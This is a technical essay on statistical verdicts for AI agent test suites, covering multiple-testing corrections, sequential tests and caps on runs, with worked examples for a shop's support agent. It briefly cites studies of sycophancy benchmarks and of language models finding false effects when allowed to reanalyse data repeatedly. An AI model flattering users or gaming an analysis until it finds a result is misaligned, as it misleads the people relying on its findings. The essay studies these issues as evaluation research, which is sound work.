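| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 12% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 72% | 2.5% |

For the online shop's 20 scenarios, the actual chance of at least one false failure is closer to 50%, because the Wilson interval is an approximation. With 200 runs and a threshold of 0.85, it gives a false failure 3.4% of the time for each scenario.

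Few agents are exactly at the threshold on every scenario, and a small margin above it makes a false suite failure much less likely. If the support agent's true pass rate were 0.87 on all 20 scenarios, the chance of a false failure would be about 7%. At 0.90, it would be under 0.1%.

### A false pass needs every deficient scenario to slip through

Now suppose the refund scenario is deficient. It has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing, and the suite can't pass unless it does, so the chance of a false suite pass is also at most about 2.5%. The other 19 scenarios can only lower that chance. If a second scenario is also deficient and its errors are independent of the first's, the upper limit drops to 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%.

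The 2.5% limit applies to one test of one version of the agent. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) uses the same logic to decide whether a new model may replace an old one. The old model stays unless the results show, on every slice of the data, that the new one is not worse by more than a set tolerance. The proof requires the developers to choose the new model before they see the results used to certify it.

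Suppose the shop instead tests ten versions of its agent and releases whichever passes. If each version is just below the threshold on refunds and nearly perfect on everything else, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. The chance of a false pass grows with each version tested, even though it doesn't grow as scenarios are added. The shop should choose a version using other data and then run the suite only on that version.

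### Union-intersection and intersection-union tests

Statisticians treat failing a suite and passing it as separate tests, each with its own *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the test may reject.

To fail the suite, the shop has to reject the hypothesis that every scenario meets its requirement. This hypothesis is an intersection of 20 conditions. A bad enough result on any one scenario rejects it, so the set of results that lead to rejection is a union, and the test is called a *union-intersection test*. The method goes back to Roy's *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction* (1953), and *A New Class of Multivariate Tests Based on the Union-Intersection Principle* (Olkin and Tomsky, 1981) credits Roy with the principle. A familiar example is the two-sided t test, which rejects a proposed average if the data are either too high or too low (Purdue University, *Hypothesis Testing*).

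To pass the suite, the shop has to reject the hypothesis that at least one of the 20 scenarios is deficient. This is an *intersection-union test*, because the hypothesis is a union and rejecting it requires good results on every scenario.

Berger worked out the properties of this second test for factory products in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (a 1980 report, published as an article in 1982). One example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Berger tests each property separately at level α, the accepted error rate, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The chance of accepting bad fabric is then also at most α, by the argument used above for the refund scenario.

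The proof does not assume that the nine measurements are independent. This matters because some are probably correlated and, as Berger notes, a realistic model of all nine together would be very hard to build. The same is true of 20 scenarios that share one language model.

Berger also showed that, under mild conditions, the chance of a false pass can get arbitrarily close to the limit, α, when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent. The shop therefore can't make each scenario easier to pass just because all 20 have to pass. If it allowed each scenario a 10% chance of a false pass, an agent that was deficient only on refunds could pass the suite almost 10% of the time.

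Under stricter conditions, no rule in a broad class accepts good products more often while keeping this guarantee. The class includes rules that let a strong result make up for a weak one. Berger's guarantee has to hold even for a product that is perfect in every respect but one, and a compensating rule would let that product through. Lord found that some compensation is best when exam scores are noisy, but that argument relies on the abilities being closely related. The shop needs Berger's guarantee if it wants protection against an agent that is excellent at everything except refunds.

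### The precedent from clinical trials

Drug regulators have dealt with the same asymmetry for a long time. A trial often has several *endpoints*, which are outcomes used to judge whether a drug works. The US drug regulator's guidance, the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), treats two situations in opposite ways:

- **All endpoints must succeed.** A trial of a migraine drug may have to show that more patients are free of pain after two hours, and also that more are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. No correction is necessary, because there is only one way for the trial to succeed.
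- **Any one endpoint is enough.** A drug for burns may either close wounds faster or reduce scarring, and either effect would be valuable. The trial has two chances to succeed by luck, so it needs a correction.

In the second situation, a useless drug with a 2.5% chance of a lucky result on each endpoint has about a 5% chance of at least one lucky result with two independent endpoints, and about a 22% chance with ten. In a podcast about the guidance, the FDA compares this to a 10% chance of rain today and a 10% chance tomorrow, which make the chance of rain on at least one day close to 20%.

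A suite pass resembles the migraine trial because every scenario has to succeed, while a suite failure resembles the burn trial because any one of 20 results is enough to cause it. The precedent therefore shows that the failure verdict needs a correction. But the FDA corrects to keep useless drugs off the market, whereas the shop would correct to avoid blocking a good agent, so the shop still has to decide how much a false failure matters.

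Requiring every endpoint to succeed also makes it harder for a good drug to pass. A drug with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both. The FDA recommends making up for this with a larger trial. It rejects some people's suggestion of testing each endpoint at 0.06 or 0.07 instead of 0.05, because that would weaken the evidence on each endpoint. It also advises caution about requiring more than two endpoints. A good agent with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent scenarios would pass the whole suite about 1% of the time, and most of the other runs would be inconclusive.

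### The Bonferroni and Holm corrections

Both common corrections limit the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of at least one false rejection in a group of tests. For the shop, a false rejection is a false failure of a scenario.

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the suite's error rate to at most 5%, the shop allows each of the 20 scenarios an error rate of 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the scenarios' separate chances, which is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05. This holds whether or not the scenarios are independent.

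Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on this by relaxing the cut-off after each rejection:

1. Calculate a p-value for each scenario, which is the chance of a result at least this bad if the true pass rate were exactly at the threshold.
2. Put the p-values in order and compare the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 20. If it is no larger, that scenario fails.
3. Compare the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 19, the one after that with 0.05 ÷ 18, and so on.
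4. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off. Neither that scenario nor any with a larger p-value fails.

Suppose these are the shop's five worst results, each out of 200 runs:

| Successes | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Fails under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.00004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Both |
| 152 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | Both |
| 154 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | Both |
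| 156 | 0.0028 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | Holm only |
| 160 | 0.024 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | Neither |

Without a correction, all five scenarios would fail.

Holm's procedure relaxes the cut-off as it goes, but the chance of failing any good scenario is still at most 5%. Suppose 17 of the 20 scenarios are good, meaning they meet their requirement. Before the procedure reaches the first of those 17, it can have failed at most the three deficient ones, so the cut-off at that point is no higher than 0.05 ÷ 17. It can therefore fail a good scenario only if at least one of the 17 has a p-value of 0.05 ÷ 17 or less. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance of that is at most 5%.

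Holm's procedure never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni's and often rejects more. In one of Holm's examples, four of ten tests have no effect to find, four have a very large effect and two have a moderate one. Holm's procedure detects both moderate effects 57% of the time, compared with 44% for Bonferroni's.

The choice between the two methods doesn't affect the suite verdict, though. The suite fails if at least one scenario fails, and that depends only on the smallest p-value, which both methods compare with 0.05 ÷ 20. Holm's later steps only determine which other scenarios fail, which is still useful to the people who have to fix the agent. If the refund scenario is deficient but comes out inconclusive, and the delivery scenario fails by mistake, the suite verdict is right but the team will spend its time on the wrong problem.

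### What the correction costs

The stricter cut-off makes real faults harder to detect. Without a correction, a scenario fails at 160 successes or fewer out of 200. At Holm's first step, the limit falls to about 155. If the agent's true pass rate on refunds is 0.78, seven percentage points below the threshold, the chance that the refund scenario fails drops from about 78% to 46%. Restoring the 78% chance of detecting the fault would take roughly 350 runs per scenario.

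The missed cases become inconclusive rather than passes, because a pass still takes 180 successes and an agent with a true rate of 0.78 almost never reaches that number. The correction therefore doesn't weaken the protection against false passes, as long as the shop doesn't release an agent on an inconclusive verdict.

In return, the chance of a false suite failure when all 20 scenarios are exactly at the threshold falls from about 50% to about 6%. This rate is slightly above the intended 5% because the Wilson interval is approximate. An exact calculation would put the limit at 154 successes and the error rate at about 3.5%.

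The correction should apply only to fail verdicts. Bhardwaj's verdict function uses one interval for both verdicts, so a tester could easily widen the whole interval. A pass would then require 185 successes instead of 180, and a scenario with a true pass rate of 0.90 would pass only 14% of the time instead of 56%. The shop would get extra protection against false passes, which Berger's result shows it doesn't need.

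Lowering the cut-off creates a different problem in the comparison with an older version, where a scenario passes if its p-value is above the cut-off and the test had enough power. Suppose the shop lowers the cut-off to 0.0025 but still calculates power at 0.05. With 250 runs of each version, an agent whose pass rate has dropped from 90% to 80% would then pass about 37% of the time, compared with 7% before the correction. Calculating power at the new cut-off prevents this, but raises the required number of runs of each version from 215 to 418.

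Correcting for multiple tests can remove many significant results. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) tested how asking a language model for one style, such as a professional tone, changes others, such as friendliness. Across 16 groups of 156 tests, 1,798 results were significant without a correction, 1,400 with Holm's method and 1,347 with Bonferroni's. The paper stresses that a result losing significance after correction is not evidence of no effect. The same applies to a scenario that the correction makes inconclusive.

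Some results that lose significance after correction for multiple tests may still be real. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared customer-service agents with and without added control steps, called gates. In the retail tasks with GPT-4.1, the gates turned 17 successes into failures and only 4 failures into successes. The p-value was 0.030, but Holm's correction for eight tests raised it to 0.240. The study then examined two runs and found a fault in a gate that could produce this pattern. A team that stopped at the corrected p-value could have missed the fault.

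The shop can divide its 5% unevenly among the scenarios, since the FDA allows unequal Bonferroni shares in a trial if they are fixed in advance. For example, the shop could give half to the record-deletion scenario and divide the rest among the other 19. Record deletion would keep its original limit of 160 successes, while the limit for the others would fall to 154. Acts that must never happen need no correction, because if the agent never does something, the chance of seeing it do so is zero, however many scenarios there are.

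The shop also has to decide which tests belong to the group. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one result was significant when the group included only one main test per model and question, but not when it included every comparison in the paper. The study used the smaller group, arguing that repeating a test to confirm it should not make the correction stricter. This is reasonable, but a tester who chooses the group after seeing the results can often get the answer they prefer. For a suite, the natural group is every scenario that can make the suite fail, which excludes scenarios the shop runs only for information.

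### Two meanings of α in AgentAssay

Bhardwaj's framework uses the symbol α for both errors. It is the highest acceptable chance of a false failure in Definition 3.5 and an upper limit on the chance of a false pass in Theorem 3.1.

Both usages have precedents. α usually limits Type I errors. Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL*, use that term for reporting a violation in a system that has none, while Berger uses it for accepting a bad product. The difference matters little in a single scenario, since a 95% interval keeps both errors below 5% in the shop's test. In a suite of 20, one error can reach 40% while the other stays at 2.5%, and "tested at α = 0.05" could refer to either.

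The ambiguity affects how readers understand the remark on the Holm correction, because Bhardwaj does not name the hypotheses it applies to. In Bhardwaj's comparison of two versions, the null hypothesis is that the new version is no worse, and rejecting it leads to a fail, so the correction controls false failures. A reader thinking of Theorem 3.1 could believe the correction protects against false passes and might therefore feel safer releasing an agent.

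The remark also leaves out Holm's instruction to stop at the first p-value that is not below its cut-off. As written, it fails any scenario whose p-value is below the cut-off for its rank. Suppose two scenarios have p-values of 0.03 and 0.04. The first is above its cut-off of 0.025, so Holm's procedure stops and neither scenario fails. A tester who followed the remark literally would go on to compare 0.04 with 0.05 and fail the second scenario, although its result is better than the first one's. Without the stopping step, the guarantee no longer holds for every kind of dependence between scenarios.

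### Scenarios that err together

The 40% figure assumes independent scenarios, but the shop's scenarios share a language model, a server and often an evaluator. If each of the 20 scenarios has a 2.5% chance of a false failure, the suite's chance can be anywhere from 2.5%, if all 20 always err together, to 50%, if no two ever err together. When errors tend to coincide, the suite's chance is usually below 40%, and the Bonferroni and Holm corrections are stricter than necessary.

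Shared errors have the opposite effect on false passes. Two deficient scenarios both pass about 0.06% of the time if they err independently, but 2.5% of the time if they always err together. The 2.5% limit still holds when they err together, but the second scenario adds no protection.

In ordinary software, *flaky* tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code, often fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2025) studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to clusters that tended to fail at the same time, with an average of 13.5 tests per cluster. Network problems are a common cause, according to earlier work described in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026). An agent suite that relies on one model provider and one test server has the same weakness.

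A shared fault can also lower every pass rate at once, and correcting for the number of scenarios then offers little protection. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on a benchmark of command-line tasks differed by six percentage points between the test machines with the most and the fewest resources. Suppose a weak server lowers the support agent's true pass rate from 0.87 to 0.81 on all 20 scenarios. The suite would fail almost every time, and still more than 90% of the time with the stricter limit of 155 successes. The statistics correctly reflect the agent's pass rate on that server, but the verdict is wrong for any customer whose conversation runs on a better one.

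Dependence between the runs of one scenario also makes that scenario's p-value too small. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether agents use their tools safely, had three runs for each combination of settings and treated them as independent, although they shared a model and a scenario text. After a Bonferroni correction, 16 of its 18 comparisons were significant. When the study repeated the analysis with only one run per combination, 13 of those 16 were still significant, and the other three had the smallest effects. A result close to the cut-off may therefore be significant only because the runs were treated as independent.

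If several scenarios fail in the same test, the shop should look for a common cause before trying to fix them one by one. The cause may be the server or the agent. For example, a new instruction may make the agent more error-prone in every conversation. Rerunning the old version of the agent on the same server helps to tell these causes apart. If the old version's results have also dropped, the new instruction is probably not the cause.

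## How inconclusive results spread through a suite and how more runs resolve them

The worst-verdict rule guards well against false passes, but it makes a pass hard to get even for a good agent. Suppose the support agent's true pass rate is 0.90 on all 20 scenarios, five percentage points above the threshold. Each scenario passes a 200-run test about 56% of the time, and the suite passes only if all 20 scenarios do. If the results are independent, the suite passes about 9 times in a million. Typically, about nine scenarios are inconclusive and none fails, so the suite is inconclusive.

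| True pass rate on every scenario | One scenario passes | All 20 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 56% | 0.0009% |
| 0.92 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.93 | 96% | 43% |
| 0.94 | 99.1% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 99.9% | 98% |

In almost all the remaining cases, the suite is inconclusive. The shop set its threshold at 0.85, but with 200 runs per scenario, an agent needs a pass rate of about 0.94 in every scenario to pass the suite reliably. If the scenarios' results rise and fall together, an agent with a pass rate of 0.90 passes the suite more often, but at most 56% of the time.

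One mediocre scenario is enough to keep a suite from passing most of the time. If the agent is nearly perfect on 19 scenarios but has a true success rate of 0.87 on refunds, the refund scenario gets a Pass verdict about 12% of the time, and so does the suite.

More runs help by shrinking the margin an agent needs above the threshold. For an agent at 0.90 to pass the whole suite 95% of the time, each scenario needs about 950 runs, or 19,000 in total. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 19,000 would cost at least $95,000. The much simpler runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost about three cents each, so the same number would cost under $600.

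Most of these runs would be wasted on scenarios whose results were already clear after 200. The shop would rather add runs only where the result is still open and stop as soon as it is settled. But then the number of runs depends on the results, and the error rates of an ordinary confidence interval no longer hold.

### Rerunning until the verdict improves

The crudest policy is to give an inconclusive scenario 200 fresh runs, keep the new verdict if it is a pass, and otherwise try again. A scenario just below the threshold has about a 2.5% chance of a false pass on each attempt. The chance of at least one false pass is about 12% over five attempts and exceeds 50% after 28.

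Developers of ordinary software often rerun only the tests that failed, in case the failure was due to chance. For an agent, this makes the test less likely to report a real failure. A scenario with a true pass rate of 0.80 fails a 200-run test 53% of the time. If the team reports a failure only when the scenario fails twice in a row, that drops to 28%, and most of the missed failures become inconclusive results.

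Adding new runs to the old ones is better because it keeps every result. But if the shop calculates an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stops once the interval clears the threshold, each check is another chance for a lucky streak to end the test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a 2026 review of statistical practice, gives the example of a school district that checks its results after every ten pupils and would stop as soon as p fell below 0.05.

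For a scenario exactly at the threshold, checking the result every 200 runs, ten times in all, raises the chance of a false pass from 2.5% to about 10%, and the chance of a false failure by about as much. If all 20 scenarios are at the threshold, the chance that at least one fails by mistake rises from 40% to almost 90%. With no limit on the number of checks, an ordinary confidence interval will eventually exclude the true pass rate.

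Reanalysing the same runs causes a similar problem. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models analysed simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model could try a new analysis in each of ten rounds and saw the p-value every time. The models found a false effect in 9.6 to 12.5% of experiments, against an expected 5%. When they had to choose each analysis before the next batch of data arrived, the rate was 5.4 to 7.9%. A team that adjusts its evaluator or its rule for discarding runs after seeing an inconclusive verdict takes the same risk.

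The shop can check the results more than once if it plans for this in advance. For example, it could check each scenario after 200 runs and, if necessary, again after 1,075, allowing each check half the usual error rate. A scenario then passes with at least 182 successes at the first check, instead of 180, or at least 940 at the second. The chance of a false pass is still about 2.5% at most. An agent with a success rate of 0.90 passes the suite at least 95% of the time, after about 15,000 runs on average. An agent with a success rate of 0.95 finishes nearly every scenario at the first check and needs only about 4,100 runs.

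### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

A test can also check after every single run. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how in the 1940s, and Bhardwaj adapts Wald's method, the *sequential probability ratio test*, to agents. In Bhardwaj's example the threshold is 0.90, and a drop of ten points matters. The test works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable pass rate, 0.90, and an unacceptable one, 0.80. The rates in between are the *indifference region*, where the tester will accept either verdict.
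2. Choose the error rates. Here an agent at 0.90 may fail at most 5% of the time, and an agent at 0.80 may pass at most 10% of the time.
3. After each run, update the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results so far at 0.80 divided by their probability at 0.90. It starts at 1. A success multiplies it by 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.89, and a failure multiplies it by 0.20 ÷ 0.10, or 2.
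4. Pass the scenario if the ratio falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.95, about 0.105. Fail it if the ratio rises to 0.90 ÷ 0.05, which is 18. Otherwise, do another run.

An agent with no failures passes after 20 runs. Each failure requires about six more successes to offset it. An agent that fails its first five runs gets a Fail verdict immediately, because those failures bring the ratio to 32.

Wald's formula divides the average distance to the boundary by the average step per run, both on a logarithmic scale. It gives about 54 runs for an agent at 0.90 and about 54 for one at 0.80. Bhardwaj reports 52 and 34, but the second figure does not follow from the formula printed just above it. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 100, so the real saving is roughly half in both cases. (Anyone implementing the test should also follow Bhardwaj's main definition and not the appendix,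 where the labels on the two boundaries are swapped.)

No other test with these error rates needs fewer runs on average when the agent's pass rate is 0.90 or 0.80. This test takes longer when the pass rate is between the two. At about 0.855, it needs 80 runs on average, and a single test can go well past 100.

Bhardwaj reports that the test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100 in experiments, a reduction of 78%. But no agent in that comparison failed a run, and testing an agent that sometimes fails would take more runs.

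*agent-risk* (2026) applies the same type of test to the rate of harmful outcomes after someone changes an agent. The test keeps a running score that rises with each harmless outcome and falls with each harmful one, and it certifies the change once the score is high enough.

### An undecided verdict near the threshold

Wald's test always ends in a pass or a fail, even when the true rate is near the threshold. In the example above, an agent with a true rate of 0.855 passes 56% of the time, although the nominal threshold is 0.90. A pass is good evidence only that the true rate is above 0.80.

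The online shop requires 0.85, so it could move the indifference region up and compare 0.90 with 0.85. That would protect the shop against false passes, but an agent at 0.86 would usually fail despite meeting the requirement. If the shop compared 0.85 with 0.80 instead, an agent at 0.84 would usually pass.

Younes (2006), in *Error Control for Probabilistic Model Checking*, solves this by allowing a third result, "undecided". The method sets separate limits on the probabilities of a false failure (α), a false pass (β) and an undecided result (γ). The first two limits hold for every true pass rate, even those right next to the threshold. The third holds only outside the indifference region, because the result for an agent very close to the threshold will often be undecided.

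The shop can get such a test by running two of Wald's tests on the same runs:

- **The upper test compares 0.90 with 0.85.** If it ends in favour of 0.90, the scenario passes.
- **The lower test compares 0.85 with 0.80.** If it ends in favour of 0.80, the scenario fails.
- **If both end in favour of 0.85,** the scenario is undecided.

An undecided verdict of this kind is more informative than one caused by running out of money. The shop can conclude that the agent is probably within five points of the threshold, and that more runs of the same test are unnecessary unless it wants to draw a finer distinction. Finer distinctions require many more runs. For example, with an upper test of 0.875 against 0.85, an agent at 0.875 would need about 1,400 runs per scenario to pass.

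Younes also extends the limits to conjunctions, which are statements that several properties all hold. A suite pass is such a statement, so the shop can work out what the limits for one scenario imply for 20:

| Result for the suite | Limit with 20 scenarios | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | β | A deficient scenario has to pass by mistake |
| False failure | 20α | Any one of 20 scenarios can fail by mistake |
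| Undecided, with every true rate at 0.90 or above | 20γ | Any one of 20 can hold up the pass |
| Undecided, with some true rate at 0.80 or below | β + γ | That scenario has to avoid a fail verdict |

These limits hold even if the scenarios are not independent. The last two rows show why inconclusive results mostly affect good agents. A bad agent's suite fails as soon as one deficient scenario fails, no matter how many others are undecided, but a good agent needs a clear result on all 20.

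To let an agent at 0.90 pass the suite 95% of the time, the shop needs a γ of about 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025 in the upper test. With a β of 0.025, Wald's formula gives an average of about 340 runs per scenario for an agent at 0.90 and about 110 for one at 0.95. All 20 scenarios together take about 6,800 runs for the first agent and 2,200 for the second, compared with 19,000 for a fixed test that gives the agent at 0.90 the same chance of passing.

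The number of runs needed varies widely around these averages. Even when every scenario has a true rate of 0.90, about half the time at least one of the 20 needs more than 900 runs. The limit on undecided results applies only to agents outside the indifference region. If the agent's true rate on refunds is 0.86, that scenario will usually be undecided, and so will the suite.

*ProbeID* (2026) uses a similar zone to decide whether a replacement for one of an agent's software tools behaves like the original. When the number of test inputs is fixed, it determines the smallest difference the check can detect. The sequential version fixes that difference in advance and lets the number of inputs vary. It rejected every bad replacement it could detect, using 12.5 inputs on average, whereas the fixed check needed 64 before it stopped accepting them. Good replacements took more inputs, but the sequential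 version accepted 76 of 77 within 128.

### What a cap on runs does

A sequential test can continue indefinitely, so testers usually cap the number of runs. If a scenario reaches the cap without a decision and the tester records it as inconclusive, the limits on false passes and false failures still hold, though fewer scenarios get a decision. Those limits no longer hold if the tester forces a verdict at the cap, for example by passing every scenario with an observed rate above the threshold.

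For routine tests during development, Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 runs per scenario and says this is enough to detect drops of 15 percentage points or more. But Bhardwaj's own formula for comparing two versions requires 106 runs of each to detect a drop from 0.90 to 0.75 with 90% power. With 30 runs of each, the power is about 47%. Even if the tester knew that the old version's rate was exactly 0.90, 30 runs of the new version would detect the drop only about 65% of the time.

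The cap also keeps good agents from passing. In the sequential test of 0.90 against 0.80, an agent can pass within 30 runs only if the first 20 runs all succeed, or if exactly one of them fails and the next six succeed. An agent with a 0.90 success rate passes 27% of the time, is inconclusive about 72% of the time, and has practically no chance of passing a suite of 20. An agent with a 0.75 success rate fails about half the time, and most of its other results are inconclusive. Thirty runs are enough to catch an agent that has broken down completely, which may be all a developer wants after a small change, but they are not enough for a release.

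In Bhardwaj's procedure for the release gate, the sequential test is used only to collect runs, and the verdict comes from the ordinary comparison with the old version, including its power requirement. An agent that succeeds on every run leaves the sequential test after about 20 runs, far too few to meet that requirement for a ten-point drop, so the procedure, taken literally, gives a flawless agent an inconclusive result. The comparison also uses a formula that assumes a fixed number of runs, but here the number depends on the results. The verdict should come from the sequential test itself.

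Bhardwaj also proposes a "warm start", which uses the results of an earlier test to set the starting point of the likelihood ratio. This saves runs, and Bhardwaj expects an outdated starting point to do little harm if it rests on 20 or fewer earlier runs. But in the example with 0.90 and 0.80, 20 earlier successes in a row already put the ratio below the boundary for a pass, so a new version of the agent would pass without being run. The guarantee requires the new version's pass rate to be close to the old one's. The test is supposed to find out whether it is, so each version should start from a ratio of 1.

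A cap should be well above the average length of the test. For the shop's pair of tests, where an agent at 0.90 needs 340 runs on average, a cap of 1,000 would leave at least one of the 20 scenarios unfinished about a third of the time. A cap of 1,500 would do so about 6% of the time.

### Intervals that allow checking at any time

Wald's test requires the tester to follow one rule from beginning to end. In practice, testers look at partial results, pause, and continue when they find more money. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee holds only if the number of observations is fixed in advance. The alternative is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The tester can stop at any time and for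 any reason without losing this guarantee.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version. After n runs, the interval extends on either side of the observed rate by

b = √[ ln(2/δₙ) ÷ 2n ], with δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²)

where δ is the total error allowed, such as 0.05. The share of the error spent on check n, δₙ, shrinks fast enough that all the shares, added up forever, come to δ.

This interval is easy to calculate, but it requires far more runs than the shop needs. After 200 runs it extends 19 percentage points either way, and an agent at 0.90 would typically need about 4,200 runs to pass. Much of the excess comes from allowing for a check after every run. If the shop checks only every 200 runs and divides the allowed error among those checks, the agent would typically need about 1,800 runs with the same formula. With an exact interval for success-or-failure data and the same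 division of error, an agent at 0.90 will more often than not pass by the second check, at 400 runs.

Newer methods work like a series of bets. To test the claim that the refund scenario's true rate is 0.85 or lower, the shop starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 0.90 ÷ 0.85, about 1.06, after each success and by 0.10 ÷ 0.15, about 0.67, after each failure. The bet is fair if the true rate is 0.85 and loses on average if the rate is lower. In both cases, the stake has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The shop can therefore check the stake after every run and pass the scenario if it reaches 40, while keeping the chance of a false pass at 2.5% or less.

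This stake is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio from the upper test, so the number of runs is about the same, around 340 at a true rate of 0.90 and 110 at 0.95. Unlike Wald's test, the bet has no second boundary at which the shop must give up. But it makes money in the long run only if the true rate is above about 0.876, so an agent at 0.86 might never pass. Published methods spread the stake over several bets or adjust it as results come in. Repeating the process for every possible pass rate and keeping the rates that no bet has ruled out gives a full confidence sequence.

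A fail verdict needs a separate bet in the opposite direction. A mistaken fail in any of the 20 scenarios fails the whole suite, so the stake in this bet must reach 400 to keep the chance of a false suite failure below 5%. If the true rate is 0.80, a bet designed to detect that rate reaches 400 in about 660 runs on average. Passes don't need this correction for the number of scenarios.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in the same way for programs that improve themselves. In each round, a program proposes several edited versions of itself, and a version qualifies only if it meets the requirement for every group of tasks, such as a gain on some groups and no loss on others. The evidence needed to accept a version depends on the number of versions but not on the number of groups. The evidence needed to reject one rises with the number of groups,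 because a mistake on any group would be enough to reject a version that qualifies.

Wang and colleagues' test has three possible verdicts: a named version is accepted, none is better, or the result is "undecided" because the budget ran out. In six recorded series of rounds, the test settled every round after reading an average of 19.4% of the possible scores, and it made no wrong decisions. A method that assumed only the best and worst case for every missing score needed 39.9%. But the test uses one stored run of each version on each task, and its guarantee covers only those stored scores, so the shop can't use it to learn how often an agent would succeed if it tried the same task again.

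In Wang and colleagues' method, the tester must draw a random order for the tasks before each round but can choose which version to test next and when to stop. The shop can likewise switch between its inconclusive scenarios as results come in, starting with the one most likely to fail, without weakening the guarantee.

Other recent evaluations stop at different points:

- **When a rate is clearly on one side of a limit.** *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers to one prompt until the rate of unacceptable answers is certified as above or below a limit. This is the closest match to a single scenario.
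- **When one answer is clearly the most common.** Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, sample a model's answers to a question until a chosen answer has beaten every rival. As with a suite pass, every comparison has to succeed.
- **When the interval is narrow enough.** *AV-AIVAT* (2026) does this for agents that play games with hidden information, and *CELEUS* (2026) for scores on benchmarks. At its stopping point, an interval five percentage points wide, the *CELEUS* interval missed the true value less than 5% of the time on every dataset.

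A narrow interval is useful for publishing a score, but it does not guarantee a verdict. An interval from 0.83 to 0.88 is only five points wide and still contains the shop's threshold. The Bayesian approach in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) can also stop without a verdict, because it updates a probability distribution for the model's performance after each batch and stops once that distribution is narrow enough. It also assumes that the model's behaviour stays the same during the test, which is harder to defend as a test stretches over days.

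*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains that if the number of runs is known in advance, a sequential method that is valid at every stopping point cannot have more power than the best test for that number, and in practice it has less. An ordinary interval is therefore the better choice for a team that always does exactly 950 runs, but a team that expects to check its results early, or does not know how good its agent is, will usually save runs with a sequential method.

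### How random-number testers handle suspicious results

People who test random-number generators have long had the same problem. A *generator* is a program that produces numbers meant to look random, and testers check it with a *battery* of a hundred or more statistical tests. Even a perfect generator will get a few suspicious results by chance. In *Automation of statistical tests on randomness to obtain clearer conclusion*, Haramoto writes that testers usually respond by repeating the test with more data, and turns this habit into a fixed procedure.

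If the p-value lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the generator passes the test. If it is within 0.00000001 of 0 or 1, the generator fails. Otherwise, the tester runs a new test with twice as many fresh numbers, giving up after, say, six rounds. A generator called TT800 had a first p-value of 0.00016, which was suspicious but inconclusive. By the fourth round, its p-value was below 0.000000001.

Haramoto applied the procedure to 96 tests from a standard battery. For most generators, it took three to five times as long as the original battery. Many generators failed more tests than before, including one that went from 10 failures to 19. But Haramoto found no generator that passed the whole original battery and failed under the new procedure. If one failure is enough to reject a generator, the extra computing changed no overall verdict. It mainly showed more clearly what was wrong with generators that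 had already failed.

The procedure almost never fails a good generator, because a p-value that extreme rarely occurs by chance. It is less reliable at catching flawed generators, which get a new chance to land between 0.1 and 0.9 in every round and need only one such result to pass. In Haramoto's first example, a generator chosen for its known weakness failed twice, then passed on the third attempt with a p-value of 0.2 in the first round. For the shop, this would amount to rerunning the tests until the agent passes.

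*dieharder*, another battery, keeps the old data and adds to it. According to the manual published by Debian, the program labels a p-value below 0.005 "weak" and one below 0.000001 "failed". Its "resolve ambiguity" mode adds data until a weak result clearly passes or clearly fails. The project's home page, *rgb's Books*, contrasts this with leaving a generator in the "limbo" of a failure at the 1% or 5% level. The program does not correct for repeated checking, but a good generator is still unlikely to fail by chance because the cut-off is so strict.

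The shop cannot simply copy that cut-off, because each of its results takes a whole conversation, while a computer can produce millions of random numbers in a second. With a p-value cut-off of 0.000001, a scenario would need about 1,100 runs to have an even chance of failing an agent whose true pass rate is 0.80.

Debian's *dieharder* manual also warns about the program's "test to destruction" mode, which keeps adding data until the generator fails or a cap is reached. Many of the tests rely on approximations, and with enough data even an excellent generator will fail because of a small error in the test. The manual therefore recommends running a trusted generator through the same process. If the trusted one fails after a similar amount of data, the test is probably at fault.

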